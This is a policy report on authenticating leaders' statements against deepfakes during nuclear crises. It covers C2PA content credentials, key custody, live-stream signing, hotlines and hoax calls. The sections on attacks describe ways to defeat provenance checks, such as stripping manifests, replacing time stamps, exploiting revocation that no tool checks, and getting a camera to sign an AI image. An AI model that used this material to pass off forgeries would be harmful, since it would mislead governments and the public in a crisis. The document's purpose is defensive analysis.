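# Authenticating leaders' statements against deepfakes in a nuclear crisis

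## What has to be authenticated, and for whom

Authenticating a leader's statement means giving other people a way to check that it came from that leader. Governments have done this for centuries with seals, couriers and codes. Deepfakes have made it more pressing. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A deepfake could show a president announcing a nuclear attack, threatening one or ordering a surrender, and in a crisis people might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

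A deepfake video takes few resources to make. *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a Brookings Institution report (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), describes a research system called TREAD. Someone records 15 to 20 minutes of video of himself, the researchers add a photograph and a voice recording of the target, and the software trains for several hours. The target then appears to say whatever the first person says on camera. The team used free public code and estimated that the hardware cost at most about $10,000. The tools have become cheaper and better since.

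One defence is detection, which means checking a suspect file for traces of forgery, such as lips that don't match the sound or odd borders around a face. Byman and colleagues doubt that this can last, because a forger who gets hold of a new detector can train his own software against it until the fakes pass.

Authentication starts from the genuine message instead. The speaker attaches something a forger can't copy, or uses a channel the listener already trusts. The usual attachment is a digital signature, a code made with a secret key that lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed a file and whether it has changed since. This avoids the race with the forgers, but a missing signature doesn't show that a message is fake. A phone recording of a president at a private dinner carries no signature and may be real. A missing signature is informative only if the government signs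 everything it issues and the person looking at the clip knows that.

### Why a forged video cannot order a launch

Nuclear launch orders already have their own authentication. In the United States, the president proves his identity to military officers with a code from a card that he or an aide carries. The officers then transmit a coded order, and the crews of submarines and missile silos compare it with sealed codes in their safes before they act. A video on social media plays no part in this process, however realistic it is. Other nuclear-armed states publish less about their procedures.

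The codes protect the order but not the reasoning behind it, so a forgery would have to influence what people believe before anyone gives an order. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes nuclear use as the end of a long process involving many connected systems. The decision window, the time leaders have to deliberate, might be days or weeks, or only minutes if they intend to fire before incoming missiles land.

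*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Erin Dumbacher, *Foreign Affairs*, 2025) describes how a fake speech could make a false alarm look real. If US sensors reported an attack, officials would try to confirm it using satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and the foreign press. If they mistook a forgery for confirmation and launched an intercontinental missile in response, it would reach its target within half an hour and nobody could recall it.

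### Four audiences

The rival government is the most dangerous audience because it is the one that might fire. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Sylvia Mishra quotes the forensics expert Hany Farid, who fears a fake recording of a world leader announcing that he has launched nuclear weapons. She thinks such a video would create uncertainty even if experts exposed it quickly. A signed statement would let the rival's analysts check a text or video without trusting whoever passed it on. A hotline, a dedicated line kept for crises, would let them ask the other government about it. Neither would show whether the leader was being honest, which is usually what a rival most wants to know. Shahwana Binte Sohail (2026), of the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, wants India and Pakistan to expand their existing arrangements to include cooperation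 on digital verification and common protocols for identifying synthetic media.

Allies present a different problem, because the most damaging forgery would probably pose as a leak. Byman and colleagues recount that during the Cold War the KGB circulated forged US documents that called for using nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO members, and the forgeries caused widespread anger. A modern version might be a recording of a president telling his advisers that he would not risk an American city for a European one. Signing official statements would do little to expose it, because nobody expects a leaked conversation to be signed. A private, authenticated channel could help by letting the ally ask about the recording and recognise the person answering, but the ally would also need enough trust to accept a denial.

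A country's own forces could receive false orders to retreat, surrender or move. Byman and colleagues suggest an old and fairly good remedy, which is to confirm that an order is legitimate with a code from a separate source. Nuclear crews already use such codes. Protection is weakest for people the military reaches by ordinary phone. *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage* (Kumleben and Woolley, 2020) cites reports that US forces in Korea received false evacuation orders by text message and Facebook. Forgeries can also lower morale. After an Indian pilot died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show, a deepfake showed India's air chief berating his own government over the aircraft it buys, according to BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*.

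Soldiers who have learned to expect fakes may also hesitate over real orders. In Gabon, a stilted video address by the president led critics to question whether he could still rule, and part of the military attempted a coup. Byman and colleagues note that nobody was sure whether the video was a deepfake or the president was ill. A signature could have settled whether the address came from his office, but not whether he was fit to govern.

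The public cannot launch weapons, but it can flee, jam the roads and phone networks, or demand retaliation. Kumleben and Woolley argue that public disorder can escalate a crisis because elected officials feel pressure to respond to it. Signed statements and provenance records, which show where a file came from and how it was changed, are mainly meant for the public. Ordinary people are the least likely to check these themselves, so in practice the benefit depends on phones, platforms and newsrooms doing it for them.

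### What forgeries have done so far

The clearest case of a minister of a nuclear-armed state reacting to a forgery involved no AI. Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad* recounts that on 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented threat, which it attributed to Israel's defence minister. According to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), the headline had him promising to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria. The story named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held the post.

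Three days later Pakistan's actual defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry answered the next day that the report was entirely false. Asif later deleted the tweet, according to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, and nothing worse followed.

Signed statements would have stopped Asif only if Israel had signed everything and he had thought to look for a signature. He acted on the story even though he had three days to check it and it got the minister's name wrong. A retired Pakistani ambassador quoted in The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* proposed the simpler remedy of consulting the foreign ministry first. The case fits the argument in *Pyrite or Panic* (Wilde 2025, Carnegie Endowment) that the better safeguards against deepfakes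 are institutional rather than digital.

Plain text may have done more harm in 2017, when hackers spread invented quotations from the emir of Qatar. Several Gulf states then began a confrontation with Qatar, but their quarrel predated the hack, and the quotations may have been mostly a pretext.

On 5 June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake emergency address by Vladimir Putin through a channel that people had reason to trust, the television and radio stations of Mir, a public broadcaster based in Moscow. Doak (2023) reported for the fact-checking site Logically Facts that it reached listeners in Belgorod, Rostov and Voronezh, which all border Ukraine. A voice very like Putin's announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded three Russian regions, and declared martial law, general mobilisation and an evacuation. Mir said the hack lasted around 40 minutes, according to VOA (2023).

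The address was plausible because, as the German broadcaster DW noted, real shelling had driven people out of the border areas in the preceding days. The Kremlin confirmed the hack and said it had regained control. The standard advice to rely on official channels would not have protected listeners, because the fake aired on one. Signing genuine recordings could have exposed the fake even on a hijacked channel, because the hackers would have needed Putin's key as well as Mir's transmitter, but a car radio gives listeners no way to check a signature.

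The largest test so far came in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Forged clips of officials circulated on both sides. In *The Digital Frontier*, Sagar and Mahajan (2025) reported for *India Today* that one clip showed India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, apologising for the strikes. An Indian government fact-checking unit soon debunked the clip. Another showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, regretting the loss of two JF-17 fighters.

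The Chaudhry clip fooled professional journalists. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found that it combined footage from his December 2024 press conference with new, almost certainly AI-generated audio. On 8 May the television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip as Pakistani confirmation. The *Times of India*, the *Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* ran similar stories, and all four outlets later removed or rewrote their reports. Nabiya Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, describes a loop in which a reporter picks up a claim from social media, a newsroom airs it, and the broadcast goes back to social media as proof.

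The markers that people use to judge authenticity failed too. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X and found that 179 came from verified accounts. Only 73 carried a Community Note, the platform's crowd-written correction. X's blue tick once meant that someone had confirmed the account holder's identity, but by 2025 users could buy it. ISD, which studies online disinformation, also found false claims that drew on the apparent hacking of a Pakistani government account.

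Officials were also susceptible to forgeries, although the clearest example came after the fighting had stopped. Alt News (2025) reported that on 15 May Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, cited in the Senate a *Daily Telegraph* article hailing Pakistan's air force as "undisputed king of the skies". The Pakistani broadcaster Geo News confirmed in its *Fact-Check* that the newspaper had never published the article. Forgeries and false stories also took up commanders' attention. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said that 15 per cent of operational effort was spent on countering false narratives, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* (2025).

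Nobody has publicly traced any decision to a forged clip. Khan argues that such material emboldens militaries and closes off diplomatic ways out, but she names no order that it changed. Wan writes in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", which is a judgement about risk. The Stimson Center's detailed chronology, *Four Days in May* (2025), attributes the escalation to air strikes, aircraft losses and drone raids.

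That chronology also shows a limit of digital signatures. Pakistan's military spokesmen repeatedly denied sending drones against India on the night of 7 May, although the evidence points to a Pakistani attack. When India hit back the next morning, the Pakistani public therefore saw fresh aggression rather than retaliation, and some members of the elite complained in private that their government should have struck already. The denials did come from the military, so a digital signature would have verified them even though they were probably false.

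### Who has proposed authentication

In January 2023, Byman and colleagues made one of the earlier detailed cases for authentication. They wanted governments to be able to authenticate both public and private messages in real time, and intelligence services to track the chain of custody of any recording they rely on. They also recommended pre-bunking, which means warning people of an expected forgery before it appears, as Ukraine had done before a fake surrender video of President Zelensky surfaced in March 2022. Their main proposal was a "Deepfakes Equities Process" for forgeries that democracies might make themselves, in which US agencies would weigh the benefits of using a deepfake on a high-value target against the damage to trust. This proposal conflicts with the recommendations on authentication, because a government that keeps the option of forging its enemies' voices will find it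 harder to persuade those enemies that its own messages are sincere, even if the messages are signed.

The White House took up the narrower idea of signing in February 2024, a month after robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the state's primary. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said officials wanted to verify their own communications cryptographically so that people seeing a video of the president would know it was real. SC Media's *Deepfake-proofing the president* quotes him as saying they were "trying to explore" this, but he gave few details, and the White House had published no design or date. The proposal was aimed at voters and viewers, not foreign governments in a crisis.

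Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, mainly demands that humans keep control of nuclear early warning, though her December 2025 article has deepfakes in its title. She would bar AI from early warning and from nuclear command and control. She argues that AI systems can report attacks that are not happening and that people tend to defer to them. The systems also have no real attack data to learn from, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. She calls deepfakes in open media "nearly as dangerous".

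Authentication does appear further down her list. She recommends that participants in critical national security calls consider only verified and unaltered data, and that intelligence agencies track the provenance of AI-derived information and tell policymakers when material is synthetic. She also asks for better crisis channels between nuclear-armed states, and for training that makes analysts and policymakers more sceptical of what they can't immediately verify. She does not ask leaders to sign their public statements.

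Under US law a president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them. Her most ambitious suggestion is that Congress or the executive might require future presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike, or set aside time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind the decision. She reasons that the United States can wait because enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. That seems right for the United States, but a government less sure that its arsenal would survive has a stronger reason to hurry, and would have to check the information in the time it believes it has to decide.

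## Signing a leader's public statement

Suppose a president records a video address during a crisis, and his office wants anyone, including a hostile government, to be able to check that it came from him. The main open standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard sets out how to attach to a file a signed record of its origin and edits. Engineers call this record a manifest, but its public name is Content Credentials.

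### From the camera to the viewer

The office runs the finished video file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number. C2PA uses standard functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Changing a single frame gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second video with the same hash. The hash therefore identifies this exact file, but it doesn't show who made it, because a forger can hash his own video too.

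Next the software writes the manifest, which contains the hash and a list of statements about the video, such as when and where it was recorded, which tools edited it and whether AI was used. Under C2PA, the signer vouches only for statements listed as "created", though the manifest can also include "gathered" statements from other sources. At this stage, nothing in the manifest proves who wrote it.

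To sign the manifest with RSA, one of the methods the standard allows, the signer hashes its contents to get h, then computes s = h^d mod n, where d is the secret key. The checker computes s^e mod n, where e and n are the public key. If the result is h, the signer knew d. Real systems pad the hash with extra data before signing. Finding d from the public key would require factoring n, the product of two enormous primes, which no ordinary computer can do in practice. A correct signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this manifest, and that neither the manifest nor the video it describes has changed since.

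A public key is only a number, so the viewer also needs to know whose it is. A recognised authority can issue a certificate, a document stating that the key belongs to a named organisation or product. The office can also attach a time stamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the signature existed at a certain moment.

The time stamp ought to stop people from passing off an old address as a new one, but at present it does this badly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis by a team mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found that the signed data does not refer to the time stamp, so an attacker can replace it undetected. A threat from last year's crisis could then appear to have been made this morning. As a simple precaution, the president can say the date aloud, which makes it part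 of the hashed video.

The office then publishes the video with the manifest embedded. A viewer's software hashes the video again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It also checks the signature and looks for the signer on a trust list of certificate authorities or signers that the software accepts.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two passing results. "Valid" means that the file and manifest are intact, but the signer may be unknown. A forger can get this result by signing a deepfake with a self-issued certificate in the name of the president's office. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, reports that under an early version of the standard, software treated self-issued certificates as trusted.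 C2PA has since fixed this.

Even a trusted result proves only the source of the address, not that the speech or the manifest is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed statements are accurate. If the president were too ill to appear, his staff could generate the whole video with AI and sign a manifest that lists it as a camera recording, and the video would pass every check.

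### Adding the president's name

By default, the credentials may not name the president. C2PA's trust list grew out of a programme for approving cameras, software and certificate authorities, and the signing key usually belongs to the camera or software. A trusted result might show only that a certain editing program exported the address, and a forger could export a fake video from the same program.

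C2PA's core specification leaves out personal and organisational identity, partly for privacy. The office can add it with an "identity assertion", which securely links a named person or organisation to the file. This extension comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group, a standards group associated with C2PA.

The viewer's software still has to recognise that identity. C2PA lets people use other trust lists, such as one from the news-industry body IPTC, or make their own. Making their own suits governments, because a foreign ministry could collect the president's certificate before a crisis, confirm it with his embassy and add it to its list. The NSA guidance describes a similar practice for networks cut off from the internet, where operators store certificates in advance to check software and documents.

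A live address is harder to sign because nobody can hash the whole file until the speech ends. C2PA added live video in version 2.3 of its standard, published in January 2026, and kept it in version 2.4, which was current in July. The broadcaster signs the stream in short segments. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *@svta/cml-c2pa*, a free software package for checking these streams, supports both of the standard's methods. In one, every segment carries a full signed manifest. In the other, the opening segment carries the manifest and some temporary keys, and each later segment needs only a small signed message. So the president can sign a live address, at least for people who watch it online in a player that checks the signatures. Japan's broadcasters can't yet carry the credentials over the air, according to Kodera's *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine* (2026).

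### Keeping the key

Anyone who can use the president's secret key can sign statements in the president's name, so the office has to decide carefully where to keep it. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) favour a secured cloud service run by administrators with good reason to protect it. An ordinary PC is much less secure because its owner, or an intruder with the owner's privileges, can alter any program on it. A security chip can stop a thief from copying the key but does little to stop a malicious program from using it. Phones are safer than PCs, and cameras need their own secure chip before their signatures deserve much trust.

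For a president, this suggests a signing service in a protected government data centre. An attack might cut him off from it during a crisis, so his office would probably want a second key in a device that travels with him. The office would also have to decide who may approve a signature. Requiring two officials would make misuse harder, but it would take longer, and one of them might be asleep when the statement is needed. Neither the second key nor the two-person rule would help if plotters seized the whole office, because they could then sign statements with the real key.

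The office can also add an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that carries an identification number. If a website strips the manifest, software can read the number and fetch a stored copy of the manifest. The watermark often survives compression and screenshots, but these change the file so that it no longer matches the hash. Someone who finds a compressed copy of the address on social media can therefore use the watermark to locate the original, but can't treat the copy as verified. A forger could have changed one sentence of the real address and left the watermark readable, in which case software that checks only the watermark would attach the president's credentials to the forgery.

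None of this covers a public speech that hundreds of people film on their phones. Andrew Critch's *WordSig* (2022) proposes displaying a stream of QR codes beside the speaker, with a signed record of the spoken words. Anyone filming the speaker also records the codes, and viewers can compare the signed words with what they hear. The codes don't protect the speaker's tone or gestures, and a forger can crop the codes out. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz et al., 2025) proposes hiding the signature in faint changes to the lighting instead, and its signature covers the speaker's identity and facial movements.

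### What an attacker can do

Young and colleagues worked out what checking software would report after a wide range of attacks and errors. They assumed favourable conditions, in which someone makes, signs and watermarks the file in a secure cloud service. The service also stores a fingerprint, a kind of hash that stays much the same when a file changes slightly. The checks of the signature, watermark and fingerprint can each have several results, and the researchers identified 60 combinations.

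Only 20 of the 60 combinations gave high confidence. In these, either the manifest was still attached and its hash matched the file, or the manifest was gone but the watermark led to a stored copy whose hash matched. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. The combinations aren't equally likely, so these figures don't show how often checking works. The researchers expect most files to fail every check until many more people sign their files.

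Microsoft also expects nation-state attackers to be able to undermine even the best versions of provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints, even though it co-founded C2PA. A foreign intelligence service would still have to steal the president's key to forge his signature, but the easiest way around the signature is to remove it. A screenshot discards the manifest, and some social media sites strip it when people upload a file. More capable attackers can damage the watermark too, so that the genuine address circulates without any proof that it is genuine.

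An attacker can also steal a certificate's key, or misuse a device that holds one, and sign an AI-generated clip as camera footage. The owner is supposed to respond by revoking the certificate so that others stop trusting it, but C2PA makes checking for revocation optional. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, yet months later Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

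Reversal attacks make real media look synthetic, or synthetic media look real. Suppose an enemy uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of curtain behind the president in a genuine address. The tool accurately records that AI modified the file. A crude checker then labels the whole address as AI-made, and the enemy announces that the president is dead or in hiding. Young and colleagues suggest that checkers show which part of the picture changed, along with the original. The president's office can help by keeping its own signed copy easy to find.

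Finally, an attacker can flood a validation service with requests until it stops responding, then release a forgery while the service is down. Software that has the president's certificate stored locally can still check an embedded manifest, but it can't look up a watermark or check whether the certificate was revoked in the past hour because someone stole the key. It would miss fewer revocations if it regularly downloaded lists of revoked certificates, but C2PA forbids these lists and allows only queries to a server about individual certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues criticise this choice on security and privacy grounds.

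Golaszewski and colleagues found other problems that would trouble a president's office. The standard lets signers leave parts of a file outside the hash, and the team changed the location recorded in a Google Pixel photograph without the checking tool detecting it. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers also object that C2PA's approval programme, which 54 products had passed by May 2026, relies largely on what companies report about themselves, although C2PA presents it as independent assurance of security.

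Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence, and a nuclear crisis has higher stakes than either. Before their critique, in January 2025, the NSA and its partners had urged organisations to start preparing despite the standard's immaturity. They recommended authentication especially for senior officials, since a person who always signs is harder to impersonate. Both positions are reasonable, because the flaws are mostly in the systems around the signature, and some audiences need those systems more than others. An ordinary viewer depends on them completely, but a foreign ministry that already holds the president's public key can check the signature on the original file directly, and Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested.

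### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break the signatures C2PA uses now. Docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, the documentation for a C2PA software library, lists three families of permitted algorithms: RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519. Such a computer could work out the secret key behind any of them from the public key, and its owner could then sign as the president. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a signature method that the US standards agency NIST approved for resisting quantum attack, once common software libraries support it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against certain problems in lattice mathematics, the field ML-DSA is based on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) found that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA. NIST then said in its *Statement on Implications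 of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

### Who signs today

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, began a small trial in October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced several weeks of tests on some of the government's digital content, to let the public, journalists and fact-checkers confirm where it came from. The announcement directs them to Adobe's Inspect tool, which had accepted the revoked Nikon certificate.

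Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has adopted Content Credentials, starting with photographs, and so has the US embassy in Conakry, Guinea. Kodera sees a wider shift from hoping the technology would expose fakes towards using it to prove that real footage is real.

The US Defense Department has gone further than most. According to New America's *Byting Back* (2024), the defence act for 2024 required a pilot programme on the department's own media. Its public image library, DVIDS, now lets visitors click on a picture to see its credentials. The example C2PA links to is a photograph of California's governor at the launch of a debris clean-up, rather than a wartime address.

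Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst tried to take this further in December 2025 by introducing U.S. Congress' *S. 3563* (2025), which would require the department to write a roadmap for provenance technology by 1 June 2026 and brief Congress by 1 July. BillTrack50's *US S3563* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day it was introduced. Congress sometimes moves such provisions into the annual defence act, as it did with the pilot. It is unclear whether the roadmap requirement became law by that or any other route, or whether the department briefed Congress.

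The White House plan to sign the president's messages has an even less certain future. It came from an October 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House had planned to work with C2PA, but it is unclear whether any of that work continues.

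## Checking a suspect message within minutes

Suppose a video appears online in which a rival country's president announces that he has launched nuclear weapons. A duty officer has to tell her leader whether to believe it. She can look for a valid digital signature, call the other government on a line she already trusts, compare the video with satellite data and intelligence, and report any remaining doubt. How much of this she can finish depends mainly on whether missiles are in flight.

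### How long officials have

A video by itself doesn't set a deadline for a president's decision. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) distinguish decisions that a president must make in minutes from those that can take hours or days. They add that a president can always hold fire and keep gathering information, though waiting may sometimes leave the country worse off. A president has the least time when warning systems report incoming missiles.

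| Attack | Flight time | Time for the leader to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Russian land-based missile on the United States | About 30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Missile from a submarine near the US coast | About 15 minutes | Less still |
| US land-based missile on Russia | Under 30 minutes | Probably similar to the US figure |
| Missile between Islamabad and New Delhi | About 7 minutes | A few minutes at most |

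The figures for attacks on the United States come from the Congressional Research Service, which attributes the 10-minute estimate to outside analysts. NTI instead subtracts the time crews need to launch, about two minutes for missiles in silos and twelve for those on submarines, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for the warning and the decision together. Submarine launches are slower but the least urgent, because most of the submarines would survive an attack.

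The South Asian figure is a rough calculation. A short-range missile on its most efficient path flies for about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance and g is gravitational acceleration. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart, which gives 375 seconds, and the engine burn adds about a minute. A missile on a lower path, or one aimed at a base near the border, would arrive sooner.

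### Looking for a signature

Checking a signature takes a computer less than a second once the officer has the original file and the president's public key. Finding the original may take longer, because the copy on social media has probably lost its manifest. If the signature is valid and nobody has stolen the private key, the video came from the president's office, and she can move on to working out what he meant.

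More often the officer will find no signature, and what that implies depends on how many genuine clips are signed. In a hypothetical set of 200 alarming clips, half are genuine, half are fake, and no fake carries a valid signature. If 10 per cent of the genuine clips are signed, 90 genuine clips and 100 fakes are unsigned. An unsigned clip is still 47 per cent likely to be genuine, so she has learned almost nothing. If 99 per cent of the genuine clips are signed, only one of the 101 unsigned clips is genuine, a chance of about 1 per cent. For any even split of genuine and fake clips, the chance that an unsigned clip is genuine is (1 − s)/(2 − s), where s is the share of genuine clips that are signed.

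A missing signature is strong evidence of forgery only if genuine videos usually arrive with their signatures intact. Suppose an officer initially thinks a clip is 50 per cent likely to be genuine. If the president's office signs 99 per cent of its videos but websites strip the signature from four in five, an unsigned copy is still about 45 per cent likely to be genuine. For an apparent leak, the chance stays at 50 per cent, because nobody signs leaks. The starting estimate also matters. An officer who had other reasons to think the clip 90 per cent likely to be genuine should still give an unsigned copy about an 8 per cent chance, even if the office almost always signs and the signatures almost always survive.

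Without a signature, she could ask analysts to look for traces of forgery. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 AI detectors. The people did better, and their lead was larger on mobile phone footage, which a leaked clip would probably resemble. Combining human and AI judgments helped, but a quick verdict from software alone would be a poor basis for advice to a president. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) similarly argues that a detector's false alarms and misses could both harm armed forces' operational decisions.

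### Calling back on a known line

The officer's next step is to contact the other government, using a line or number her own government already has, never one that came with the message.

The best-known hotline, between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963 and carried text rather than speech. Each side encrypted its messages with a tape of random characters that it had delivered in advance through its embassy. The machine combined each character of the message with the next one on the tape, and no stretch of tape was used twice. An impostor without the tape could send only something that decrypted to gibberish, so the tape helped to identify the sender as well as keep the message secret. However, someone who controlled the cable and guessed a message's exact wording could have altered it. Modern systems usually add a separate code that reveals changes.

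Governments disclose little about how today's hotlines authenticate messages. Even a perfect system would identify the sending terminal rather than the person. US officials would know that a message came from the right room in Moscow, but they would still rely on the staff there to pass on what their president wanted to say.

Getting an answer can take much longer than checking a key. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes two such delays on 11 September 2001. Vladimir Putin, worried by the raised alert level of US forces, tried to reach George W. Bush, but the White House couldn't get through to Bush on his plane. That same morning, the North American air defence command asked three times for a civil aviation official to join a conference call. It took 14 minutes to get one, and he knew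 nothing about emergency procedures. Given these delays in reaching their own colleagues, American officials can't count on reaching a foreign president in under 10 minutes.

Some lines are also in poor condition. Walker and Wehsener cite a source saying the India–Pakistan military hotline was "noisy and unreliable" for decades and often broke down. The United States and Russia test theirs regularly, which catches faults and keeps the operators in practice. Silence caused by a fault can look hostile. In 1961 a broken link cut the US bomber command off from its missile warning stations, and its officers wondered whether an attack had begun.

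The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes an exercise held in Geneva in February 2026, in which diplomats and technologists played the leaders of four fictional nuclear-armed countries after damage to undersea cables had cut their communications. The players increasingly couldn't tell deliberate deception from technical failure, and the crisis moved faster than they could verify what they heard. Some turned to social media and public speeches, which created new doubts about credibility. Intermediaries could help authenticate messages but might cause serious delays. An exercise among invited experts can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that a government should have a second channel ready before the first one fails.

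### Impostors on the line

Calling back is a simple precaution that governments often neglect. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists 20 successful hoax calls to presidents, ministers and other senior politicians. In 2003 two Miami radio hosts reached Hugo Chávez by pretending to be Fidel Castro, and a few months later reached Castro by pretending to be Chávez. Walker links 14 of the calls, one only tentatively, to the Russian comedians Vovan and Lexus, whose victims include Emmanuel Macron, Boris Johnson and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

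Many people suspect that Russian intelligence helps the pair, though the pair deny it. Walker finds either possibility worrying. If they have help, a hostile state can place false calls to leaders fairly easily, and if they don't, people with far worse intentions than comedians can do the same.

The hoax callers mostly exploited poor procedure. Someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, then spoke to a man posing as Ukraine's prime minister in March 2022. One call to the embassy would probably have exposed the trick. IST's account of the Geneva exercise presents a 2020 hoax call to Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, as a deepfake, but Walker describes the security lapses up to 2022 as mainly procedural and treats convincing AI imitation as a future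 danger.

In June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and posed as the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable that the *Washington Post* reported the following month, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style. An official told reporters that the attempts had failed. Signal's encryption prevents eavesdropping, but anyone can choose a display name, so the foreign ministers' best check was to call the State Department.

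### What would stop them

In 2022, Walker proposed measures including exchanging encryption keys, screening calls better and using voice recognition software. Key exchange offers the strongest protection of the three. Two leaders' offices would swap public keys in person or through their embassies. When a call came in, the receiving device would send a new random number, and the caller's device would have to sign it with the matching secret key. An impostor with a cloned voice wouldn't have that key, and a recording of an earlier answer would fail because the number changes every time. Better screening is cheaper and would have stopped most of the calls on Walker's list.

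Voice recognition looks weaker now that software can copy a voice. In *Securing the Signal*, also for IST, Steins (2025) rates voiceprints as only moderately secure and highly open to misuse. He proposes that each crisis device identify its user by voice, fingerprint, face or eye. He rates eye scans the most secure, but expects fingerprints and voiceprints to be easier to introduce across several countries.

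Biometric checks would make a stolen device harder to use, but they create a problem of trust between rivals. Few presidents would give an adversary a scan of their eyes. The device could instead match the scan itself and send only the result, but the adversary would then have to trust a device that the president's own government controls. Biometric checks therefore protect better against outsiders than against a government that wants to deceive.

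Steins also suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected". These would save time on drafting and translation, and the two governments could agree in advance exactly what each code means. His other main proposal is voluntary norms for hotlines, under which governments would answer at any hour, avoid escalatory messages and follow clear authentication procedures.

A more ambitious plan is CATALINK, which the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes as an addition to existing hotlines. IST has since developed it into a blueprint for linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Each leader would have a simple messaging device called a Puck, connected to a network of radio and other links that should keep working when ordinary communications fail. This would address an outage like the one in the Geneva exercise, but only if rival leaders agreed to install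 the devices and answered the messages they received.

### When identity is not the problem

US and Russian forces in Syria had a phone line for avoiding accidental clashes. In Steins's account, Russia began using it for vague threats, and each side came to doubt the other's sincerity. Russia then warned the Americans to leave a position ahead of an attack, and they replied that they were staying. The Russians misread the reply, attacked and suffered dozens of casualties. A fingerprint scan would have made no difference, because both sides already knew who was calling. A preset code that plainly meant "we will fire if you advance" might have helped, although a commander who expects a bluff can disbelieve a code too.

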